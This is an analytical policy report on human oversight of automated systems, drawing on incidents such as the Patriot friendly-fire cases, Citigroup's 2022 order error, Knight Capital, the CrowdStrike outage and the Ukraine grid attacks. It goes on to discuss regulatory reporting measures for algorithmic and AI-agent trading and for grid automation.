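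The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot missile system's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

These numbers make false alarms a serious problem even for accurate software. If the software mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms and at most nine real ones, so at most 18% of its alarms would be real. In a war with 900 missiles and the same number of flights, up to 96% of its alarms would be real. To judge how far to trust an alarm, a crew therefore needs to know the ratio of missiles to flights as well as the software's error rate.

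The board also blamed the very poor performance of the electronic system used to identify friendly aircraft, and weak links between Patriot batteries and other air defences. The board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, so the incidents don't clearly show the effects of trusting automation too much.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. An Army briefing went further and advised crews to operate Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). But a crew operating manually could hesitate and let a missile through. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. In 2003 none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

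People can also make a fatal mistake by rejecting a machine's correct answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, decided otherwise.

### Citigroup's mistaken order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the dollar value field, which created an order for $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

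The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down and the software had used −1 as the price of the index. The total therefore appeared as −58,000,000, which looked like the sale the trader intended. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader dismissed all the others with one click, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation showing a total of about $196 billion.

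| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended order | $0.058 billion |
| Order entered | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | $7 billion |
| Accepted by a VWAP algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by further controls after trading began | $163 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. Two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

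Two monitoring teams missed the mistake. One was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were calling other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had dropped. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team sent its e-mail 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the sale. The trader found the error in a separate risk display, which showed a large and growing negative position instead of a positive one.

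Automatic limits kept most of the order off the market, and a person stopped the part that got through. A better limit would have made that intervention unnecessary. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket of shares since 2013. The London desk added one, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the incident.

### Experiments on over-reliance

Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying too much on a machine's output, and algorithm aversion for rejecting good advice because it came from a machine. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for both. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

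Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

| Changed their answer | Cadets | Public |
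|---|---|---|
| Overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates, 14% and 23%, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves. Cadets took notice of how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

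Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's, and suggest that military education and experience with AI may help. Some of the difference in trust may also come from the cadets' skill at recognising aircraft. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. Because there were only two possible answers, the public did barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

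The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones if a correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. In another experiment, reported in *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people were more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI was overconfident than when its stated confidence was accurate.

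Professionals may do better than these volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online participants, who had no stake in the task. Among experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs, evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for control rooms, but a short experiment can't reproduce years of watching a system that is almost always right. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

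### When a supervisor improves the result

A supervisor helps by correcting the machine's mistakes and does harm by overruling its correct decisions. If the machine is right in a fraction *a* of cases, and the supervisor corrects a fraction *c* of its errors and spoils a fraction *w* of its correct answers, their combined accuracy is

$$A = a + (1-a)c - aw$$

Suppose the supervisor corrects half of the machine's errors but changes 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the machine is right 90% of the time, supervision raises its accuracy to 93.2%. This is also better than the supervisor working alone, if the supervisor would be right 85% of the time. But if the machine improves to 99%, the same supervisor lowers accuracy to 97.5%, because there are few errors left to correct and many correct answers to get wrong.

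Early experiments also had mixed results. Bainbridge cites a study in which people controlled a single process better by hand, but flew better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do. In another study, computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. The cockpit result shows that automation can help a busy person, but not that the person and autopilot together did better than the autopilot would have done alone.

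Supervisors can be more useful if they know where a machine tends to fail. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that controllers work safely with tools that aren't completely dependable. They learn from daily use and from colleagues when to trust each tool and how to work around it. In the formula, this knowledge should raise *c* and lower *w*.

### Approving every action

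A common proposal for keeping automated systems under control is to require a person to approve every action. Whether this is practical depends first on how much time the person has to decide. The table uses figures and worked examples from the earlier sections, along with the Iraqi missiles' flight times.

| Action | Time available | Could a person approve each one? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relay disconnects a power line | fraction of a second | no |
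| Fast trading firm sends a message | half a second at the EU's threshold | no |
| Automatic generation control adjusts a power station | 2–6 seconds | not after any real check |
| Ship's gun fires at a missile | about 5 seconds | barely |
| Pension fund's algorithm sends a child order | 15 seconds | yes, up to 1,000 times a day |
| Traffic signal completes a cycle | 80 seconds | yes, 1,080 times a day for each signal |
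| Patriot fires at a ballistic missile | less than 3–7 minutes | yes, if the crew already understand the situation |
| Economic dispatch sets power stations' output | 5 minutes | yes, but without recalculating it |
| Air traffic controller separates two aircraft | 8 minutes | yes, as controllers do now |

Hiring more people lets a firm check more messages but doesn't remove the delay that checking adds. If a trading program sends two messages a second and each takes ten seconds to check, 20 people working continuously could keep up. Every message would still leave ten seconds late, and by then the price would probably have changed.

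Where people have enough time to approve decisions, the number of approvals becomes the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approval turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to approve, which critics also alleged about Lavender. The paper recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or those that affect vulnerable people. For other decisions, people would set the system's objectives, monitor it and review its overall performance.

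Supporters of automation can reply that people can control it without approving each action, by setting limits beforehand and reviewing the results afterwards. An engineer who spends a week choosing a relay's settings has probably thought about them more carefully than an operator could during a fault. Bainbridge also found that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

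Limits need regular review, though. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the mistaken order more than two years later. The FCA found that the old threshold would have reduced the amount sold.

Reviewing decisions afterwards works best when there are many of them and each does little harm. A city can examine a month of traffic-light timings and improve the next month's, but a review can't bring back an aircraft that a missile has destroyed. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. She wrote that the plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

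### Practice and loss of skill

Manual fallback depends on people who can still do the work. In 2023, British air traffic staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the automatic system normally handled 800. If lack of practice halved their speed, dependence on the system, measured as the share of its normal volume that staff could not process by hand, would rise from about 0.93 to 0.96 even if the software did not change.

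The argument that such skills fade is stronger than the evidence on how fast they do. The studies of process operators that Bainbridge cites compare experienced people with inexperienced ones, rather than following the same people through years of automation. She also reports a concern that the first automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned the work by hand. That problem could take a generation of staff to appear.

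Lisanne Bainbridge's simplest remedy for the loss of manual skills is to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching it to manual. For some tasks this is impossible, since nobody can do the job of a relay that acts within a fraction of a second. Operators can still practise the work around it, such as finding the fault and restoring power.

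Simulators are the main alternative. A crude one can teach how a process generally behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that its designers haven't thought of, so Bainbridge recommends that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures can't cover unforeseen faults either, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly argues that safety specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a weakness, although few of their own solutions would work without it.

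After the 2003 blackout, the task force recommended better training and certification for grid operators, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). A drill based on the blackout would have to freeze the alarms without telling the operators, so that they could practise noticing the failure as well as checking their screens by hand.

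## Software faults, shared suppliers and cyberattacks

A faulty program can repeat a mistake thousands of times a second, which leaves people less time to catch it than if a clerk had made it. On 1 August 2012, one server running old software set off 45 minutes of unwanted trading at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The firm lost more than $460 million.

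### Knight Capital's unwanted orders

Knight's order router worked much like the pension fund's execution algorithm, splitting parent orders into child orders. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what went wrong:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
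2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. Nobody retested the function.
3. The new code of 2012 reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. In late July a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work.
5. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the counter no longer told it to stop.

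Only 212 parent orders reached the old code, but they led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight had installed the new code on its servers in stages over several days. This precaution didn't reveal the fault, because the orders that triggered it only began to arrive on 1 August.

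Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring software didn't display the limit, fell behind as volume rose and couldn't stop orders. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused orders arriving there to start Power Peg too.

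Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to produce real quotes. Knight fixed that system without considering whether other systems could send mistaken orders. According to an SEC press release (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 losses without admitting or denying the findings.

### Rate, cost and time

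The damage from a repeated error is roughly

$$L = r\,c\,t$$

where *r* is the number of wrong actions per second, *c* the average cost of each and *t* the number of seconds until somebody or something stops them.

| Quantity | Calculation for Knight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 4 million trades / 2,700 seconds | about 1,480 a second |
| Cost | $460 million / 4 million trades | $115 a trade |
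| Time | 45 minutes | 2,700 seconds |
| Damage | 1,480 × $115 × 2,700 | about $460 million |

The cost per trade comes from the total loss, so the agreement in the last row doesn't test the formula. But the formula does allow comparisons. A clerk who made the same mistake by hand once every ten seconds would have made 270 trades in 45 minutes and, at $115 each, lost about $31,000.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If it had stopped after one minute, it would probably have lost less than that, because a small position is easier to sell without moving the price and the technicians' attempted repair hadn't yet spread the fault to the other servers.

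An automatic stop could have acted even sooner. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. One of the firm's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, but the router had none.

A firm can also limit how fast its software trades. If Knight had limited the router to ten trades a second, the same fault would have cost about $3 million in 45 minutes. But the router normally handled at least 1% of all US share trading, so such a low cap would have made it useless. A limit on the total position would have interfered much less with normal business.

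### When operators share software

The fault at Knight was in the company's own software, but if many companies use the same product, one fault can stop all of them, even if their systems never interact.

Suppose ten grid operators each have a 1% chance of a software failure on a given day. The table compares independent failures with failures that all come from one shared component.

| | Independent failures | One shared component |
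|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten fail | 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |
| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Average number of failures a day | 0.1 | 0.1 |

As with the 100 funds whose agents used the same model, sharing a component doesn't change the average number of failures. Failures occur on fewer days, but they hit every operator at once, leaving none to help the others. Even if the shared component accounts for only a tenth of each operator's risk, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.1%, still vastly higher than if they failed independently.

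Sharing software can still make sense. A large supplier may be able to afford better testing than ten small operators, which could cut each operator's chance of failure from, say, 1% to 0.2%. But the operators need a fallback that doesn't depend on the same product. Britain's flight-planning backup failed in 2023 because it ran the same software as the main system.

#### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

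CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and receives updates over the internet. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world. Fortune's *CrowdStrike blames ‘undetected error’ for outage that grounded thousands of flights* (2024) reports that the outage took television channels off air and disrupted banks, hospitals and retailers. Airlines cancelled or delayed tens of thousands of flights, and some emergency services also had problems.

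*The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That percentage is a poor guide to the disruption because it counts a child's laptop the same as a hospital's computer. An airline with 1,000 computers, for example, could have to ground its whole fleet if it lost the ten it needs to assign crews to aircraft.

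CrowdStrike tests its updates before release, but a bug in the testing software let this one through. The company promised to release future updates in stages. If it had first sent this update to 1% of the affected machines and waited to see whether they crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

#### Evidence on concentration

*Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that Canadian regulators used the July 2024 outage as a case study of depending on a few outside suppliers and put the losses at about $5.4 billion. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has a similar concern. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, mentions "highly concentrated third-party service providers" in a letter quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI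 Risks*.

These warnings do not measure concentration. In the announcement of its letter, the Financial Stability Board (2026) calls for resilience among critical suppliers but gives no market shares for trading software or AI models, and it does not cover the companies that supply grid-control systems.

Market shares wouldn't show whether suppliers all depend on the same company. Ten suppliers with 10% of the market each may all rent computers from one cloud company. Regulators would also need to know which components each operator uses, how much activity depends on them, and how long the operator could manage without them.

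### The attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016

Unlike an accidental fault, an attacker can choose the time and target and try to prevent repairs. On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes of each other and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia.

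CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre, reports in *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* that staff went to the substations and restored service by hand, and that the control centre switched from automatic to manual operation. The outages lasted hours, but the companies were still working under constraints after power returned.

The second attack hit a substation in the Kyiv area on the night of 17 December 2016. Engineers at Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, switched to manual mode, began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished within about 75 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*. Ukrenergo put the loss at 200 MW, around a fifth of the city's night-time consumption.

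In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, people carried out the harmful steps one by one. In the 2016 attack, software did much of that work, which made the attack easier to repeat on a larger scale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (2024). Automation can help an attacker act faster, just as it makes an accidental error repeat faster. But the attackers made programming mistakes, and the second attack achieved less than they apparently intended.

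#### How much manual controls helped

Senator Angus King's office argued in *King, Risch Reintroduce Legislation to Protect Energy Grid from Cyber-Attacks* that the 2015 attack could have been worse if Ukraine hadn't relied on manual technology. The senator was promoting a bill to study such technology for American grids. According to Fairley's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids*, both chambers of Congress later passed versions of the bill, which supported research into isolating the most critical equipment from digital control.

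The Congressional Research Service also lists manual control as one reason for Ukraine's resilience, along with the attackers' mistakes, luck, foreign help and Ukraine's growing experience. Two attacks are too few to tell how much each contributed. Manual control had risks too, because in 2016 the operators could have damaged equipment by reconnecting it without a full view of the grid.

Manual controls also need people nearby. Suppose an attack disconnects 30 substations and each takes a crew an hour to reach and restart. Thirty crews could restore them all in an hour, but five crews would take six hours. Protection relays have no manual substitute, so a grid company has to both defend them against attack and keep manual switches for restoring power.

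Missiles and drones have done far more damage to Ukraine's grid than cyberattacks have. Available generating capacity fell from 37.6 GW when Russia invaded in 2022 to 13.6 GW at the end of that year. In April 2022, Ukrainian authorities detected a cyberattack on nine substations and stopped it quickly.

A more recent attack had limited effects for a different reason. On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather, attackers targeted more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) found that the farms lost communication but kept producing electricity. This was probably because the farms' own controllers adjust the equipment automatically, without waiting for commands from the remote control centre.

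### Official warnings about AI in 2026

On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months", according to the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The agencies also expect AI to help defenders find weaknesses earlier and respond faster. They recommend mostly familiar precautions, such as limiting access to important systems, replacing unsupported software and rehearsing the response to an attack.

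In her speech eight days later, Breeden said AI's cyber capabilities were her most pressing concern for financial stability, ahead of AI agents that trade. She wanted authorities to assume that disruption at several firms at once had become more likely. By the end of August, the Financial Stability Board was also calling cyber risk the most immediate concern from the newest AI models. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned that attacks could undermine confidence across the financial system. The European Central Bank told eurozone banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with the threat, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

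These officials are describing what attackers may soon be able to do. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reports that software companies were issuing more patches, but that newly discovered flaws were not yet being widely exploited. The danger may still be growing, since attackers may need time to use a new capability, but these findings aren't evidence that AI has already made blackouts or market failures more common.

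Installing patches faster leaves less time to test them. Breeden wants banks, technology suppliers, and energy and telecoms companies to patch quickly, but she also cites CrowdStrike as proof that an update can cause an outage. Suppose a company with 10,000 computers tries each patch on 100 of them for a day. A faulty patch would then crash only 100 machines, but when the patch is sound, the test leaves the other 9,900 open to attack for an extra day. That delay becomes riskier if AI shortens the time attackers need.

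Breeden also asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems from nothing. If a main system and an independent backup each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If the backup shares the software that fails, the chance stays at 1%. A separate backup costs more because staff have to maintain and practise on two different systems. One bank could also provide basic services to another's customers, as Ukraine's banks have arranged to do since 2022.

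### Errors that automation prevents

Knight's disaster began when a technician forgot to copy a file to one of eight servers. If a technician has a 1% chance of missing each server, the chance of missing at least one of the eight is 7.7%. A program that copies the code to every server and compares the results would almost eliminate this mistake. But it would also deliver a bad update to all eight, as CrowdStrike's system did to millions of machines. Automatic copying therefore works best with a staged release, in which an update handles real work on some machines before it is sent to more.

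Automatic checks can also catch people's mistakes. In 2022, they caught about 94% of Citigroup's mistaken order. Automatic controls acted without human input in the Texas power loss and the 2010 flash crash, while Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop their own router.

These are single events, so they don't show how often automation prevents errors compared with how often it causes them. Britain's flight-planning program has a longer record, having processed more than 15 million plans before the 2023 failure. At a hypothetical rate of one serious mistake per 10,000 plans, staff entering that many by hand would have made about 1,500. A proper comparison would count the errors in the same task done both ways.

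It would also have to count the cost of the errors. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 manual errors a year at $1,000 each, for a total of $1 million. Automation that prevents 999 of them saves money if the remaining error costs $10,000, but not if it costs $460 million.

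## Reporting duties and tests that could improve the figures

Regulators already hold records that could fill some gaps in the figures on automation. For example, financial firms in the EU report whether a person or an algorithm was responsible for a trade. Other questions, such as how fast staff could work without their software, need new tests.

### Algorithm codes in EU trade reports

When an investment firm in the EU trades a share, it reports the transaction to its national regulator. The rule reproduced in ESMA's *Article 26* requires the report to identify the people and algorithms in the firm "responsible for the investment decision and the execution". ESMA's *Guidelines MiFID II transaction reporting* (2016) have separate fields for the decision and the execution. If a manager picks a share and a program buys it, the firm can name the manager in one field and the program in the other.

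A regulator could use the two fields to calculate two automated shares. Here is an invented €100 million of trading.

| Who made the investment decision | Who executed it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| algorithm | algorithm | €35 million |
| person | algorithm | €20 million |
| person | person | €10 million |
| algorithm | person | €5 million |
| blank | algorithm | €25 million |
| blank | person | €5 million |

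Algorithms executed 80% of the value. They made the investment decision for €40 million, or 57%, of the €70 million with a completed decision field. If algorithms could have decided any part of the €30 million with a blank field, their share of all decisions by value is between 40% and 70%.

Firms leave the decision field blank mainly because a client outside the firm made the decision. Finance Magnates explains that brokers don't have to fill in this field in some roles where they trade for others. The pension fund's broker might therefore report its execution algorithm and leave the decision field blank.

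Firms also have some freedom in what they report. Under the legal text reprinted by Lexaris, if a person and an algorithm were both involved in a decision, the firm decides which was "primarily responsible", using criteria it set beforehand. Finance Magnates gives the example of a broker's platform that accepts or refuses trades within set limits. The broker can name either the platform or the person who set the limits, so of two brokers with identical systems, one could report that algorithms made 100% of its decisions and the other 0%.

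A blog post on Finextra predicted that regulators would receive far more algorithm codes than traders' codes, and warned against reading this as evidence that machines were taking over the markets. This is a fair objection to the execution share, but it applies less to the decision share, because a trader who uses an execution algorithm would still appear as the person who decided.

No published analysis appears to give both shares, though the data exist. According to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), firms reported about 9.2 billion transactions in 2025. The individual reports are confidential, but ESMA publishes statistics based on them, including small investors' trading by age group. ESMA also used the reports to study where European shares trade in its *Call for Evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026).

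Publishing the two shares would require no new reporting. ESMA would have to remove duplicates, since more than one report can describe the same trade, but it already does this for other calculations. It would also have to say whether it was counting trades or each side of a trade.

The consolidated audit trail follows orders for US-listed shares and options from a broker to their cancellation or execution. US regulators could use it to measure how long orders last, as ESMA did for European shares in 2014. A very short lifetime suggests a fast machine but doesn't show who decided to trade. For futures, the CFTC could update the series by Haynes and Roberts, using the labels that CME requires.

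### Notices from energy traders

Since May 2024, the EU's energy-trading rules, known as REMIT, have required companies that use algorithmic trading to notify their national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) reports that only 671 of 21,169 registered companies (3.2%) had done so, although ACER's market surveillance has found extensive use of algorithms.

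Many registered companies rarely trade, which lowers the percentage. Only 2,812 were active on organised marketplaces in the first quarter of 2026. If all 671 were among them, they made up 24% of active companies. Some of the rest may not realise that the duty applies to them, because it covers even simple programs bought from a supplier and some order-splitting tools that exchanges provide.

According to analyses cited by ACER, automated systems executed 44% of volume on the EPEX power exchange in 2020 and 70% in 2024. The exchange's own figure for 2022, 59%, falls between the two, so the analyses may also have counted everything sent through an API, automated or not.

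From 29 October 2027, reports on standard electricity and gas contracts will include a code for the algorithm that placed the order or concluded the trade. ACER should then be able to calculate the share of volume traded by algorithms. National regulators can already ask companies to describe their algorithms' strategies and controls. If they also asked whether each algorithm used fixed rules, optimisation or machine learning, and linked the answers to the codes, they could break that volume down by technique.

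In the meantime, ACER tracks the number of order messages per trade, which has risen in both electricity and gas. This ratio is a poor substitute for algorithms' share of trading volume, because bots can raise it by sending many orders without trading any more electricity than before. In 2024, for example, Spain's regulator penalised three companies for using bots to send large numbers of orders, most of them allegedly not genuine. The aim was to slow the exchange's system and get the companies' real orders to the front of the queue. The decisions were open to appeal.

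### Registers of AI systems

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management of road traffic or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies this law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

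Providers of most high-risk systems will have to register them in an EU database. The European Commission's *Article 49* page says that certain critical-infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that these include safety components for electricity and road traffic. The EU database therefore won't give a total for these systems. Getting one would require combining the national registers, if the authorities allow it.

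Even a complete total would be a poor measure of how much of a grid runs on AI. A product that 50 grid companies use might be a single entry, and a relay with fixed rules wouldn't appear because it isn't an AI system. A demand forecast might not count as a safety component, although people rely on it to schedule power stations. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines for classifying such systems until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

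US federal agencies publish inventories of their own AI uses, though the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The inventories don't cover private power companies or trading firms. They can include AI in air traffic control, which a federal agency runs, but not conventional flight-planning software like the program that failed in Britain.

| Record | Who reports to whom | What it counts | Published total |
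|---|---|---|---|
| EU transaction reports | investment firms to national regulators | trades | apparently none for algorithms |
| REMIT notices | energy traders to national regulators and ACER | companies | 671 in early 2026 |
| REMIT algorithm codes | energy traders to ACER | trades | reporting starts in October 2027 |
| AI Act national registers | providers to national authorities | high-risk AI systems | none yet |
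| CME's labels | trading firms to the exchange | orders | CFTC figures up to 2018 |
| US federal inventories | agencies to the public | AI uses | yes, with exemptions |
| New York's inventory | utilities to the state regulator | AI uses | first reports due in November 2026 |

### Logs of approvals and overrides

None of these records shows how often people change a program's decision. A grid operator could log each recommendation with the instruction an engineer finally sent, the time the engineer had to review the recommendation, and the size of any change in megawatts.

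If an engineer accepts 990 of a program's 1,000 recommendations, the low override rate may mean that the program is excellent or that the engineer has stopped reading its recommendations. A simulator test can help tell which. If testers mix in 50 wrong recommendations and the engineer accepts 30, the engineer has caught only 40% of the errors, and most of the 990 approvals probably involved little checking.

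Asking people for reasons takes more of their time than recording their clicks. British batteries received about 540 instructions a day in one week of January 2024. Explaining each one for ten seconds would take an hour and a half a day, so it would make sense to ask for reasons only when someone overrides the program.

Staff could make the log look better by waiting 20 seconds before approving a recommendation they hadn't read. A company could also appear careful by counting trivial overrides, such as changing 100 MW to 101 MW. Recording the size of each change would expose the trivial overrides but not the waiting. If managers used the logs to blame staff for overrides that turned out badly, staff might accept recommendations they thought were wrong.

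### Timed trials of manual work

To calculate how much it depends on an automated system, a company needs to know how much of the work its staff could do by hand. Air traffic staff could test this by manually entering a copy of yesterday's flight plans while the real system kept running, so that a typing mistake wouldn't affect any aircraft.

The trial would have to last several hours, because staff who enter 60 plans in the first hour might tire and enter only 40 in the sixth. The testers should also count errors, because a team might work faster by taking less care.

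Twelve people working for six hours, twice a year, would take 144 hours of staff time a year, plus the cost of covering their normal jobs. A company could get a flattering result by choosing its best staff, giving them a week to practise and picking easy plans. A regulator could prevent most of this by choosing the shift and the plans at short notice.

Protection relays have no manual substitute, so a grid company could instead measure how long crews take to find a fault and restore power without remote controls.

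### A marker for AI agents' orders

Exchanges could add a field to each order showing whether an AI agent had chosen it. Regulators could then calculate agents' share of orders and volume, and check whether agents sold at the same time in a crash. Someone would first have to define which orders count. In one version, the field has three values:

- no agent involved
- an agent recommended the order and a person approved it
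- an agent chose the order and no person approved it

Every firm and exchange would have to change its software, which is easier for a large bank than for a company with five employees. Firms might also avoid the marker if marked orders attracted more attention from regulators. For instance, a firm could have its agent write decisions to a file, use a ten-line program with fixed rules to turn them into orders, and then claim that the program was the trader. A definition based on what chose the trade, rather than what sent the order, would prevent this.

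The marker would miss small investors who type in trades that a chatbot recommended. It would cover agents that log in to customers' accounts, but only if brokers required those agents to identify themselves.

Professional firms already report algorithm codes, and adding the technique to those codes might be cheaper than adding a new field to every order. An agent that selected a share would need its own code in the decision field, while a conventional execution algorithm could keep its existing code. This would work less well for brokers' clients, whose decisions don't appear in the broker's report.

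### Exercises in which several companies fail together

A company that tests its backup plan separately from other companies may count on help that they would need at the same time. Suppose ten grid companies use the same control software, and its supplier has four emergency repair teams. Each company's plan calls for two teams. Every plan works when tested separately, but a fault at all ten companies at once would require 20 teams.

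A joint exercise would reveal this shortage and could also show which companies depend on the same cloud service, telephone network or group of specialists. The companies could begin with a discussion, which might take a day. Measuring how much they could still do would take longer and require staff to work without the software, preferably on copies of their systems.

Participants could make the exercise too easy by choosing a supplier that few of them use, or by assuming that service returns after an hour. An outside organiser could choose the component from the companies' supplier lists and keep it secret until the exercise begins. The organiser would still miss dependencies that the companies don't know about.

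### Secrecy, cost and wrong labels

Trading firms have a legitimate interest in keeping their methods secret. A total based on billions of trades does not expose those methods, but a figure for a rarely traded share with only one algorithmic trader could reveal that firm's activity. ESMA could leave out any figure based on fewer than, say, five firms.

Security is a stronger objection for power grids and weapons. A list of the substations that staff couldn't restart by hand would be useful to an attacker. Regulators could publish a national average and keep the list confidential, though outsiders would have to trust whoever calculated it. Armed forces could wait several years before releasing the proportion of shots fired in automatic mode, or let a parliamentary committee see it in private.

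Reporting also burdens firms. ESMA is looking for ways to simplify financial reporting and decided in 2025 not to propose changes to transaction reports while that review continues. This favours using existing fields before adding new ones. If regulators need new data, they could ask firms for records from two randomly chosen weeks a year instead of a permanent log. Two weeks would probably miss rare emergencies, so firms would have to record those separately.

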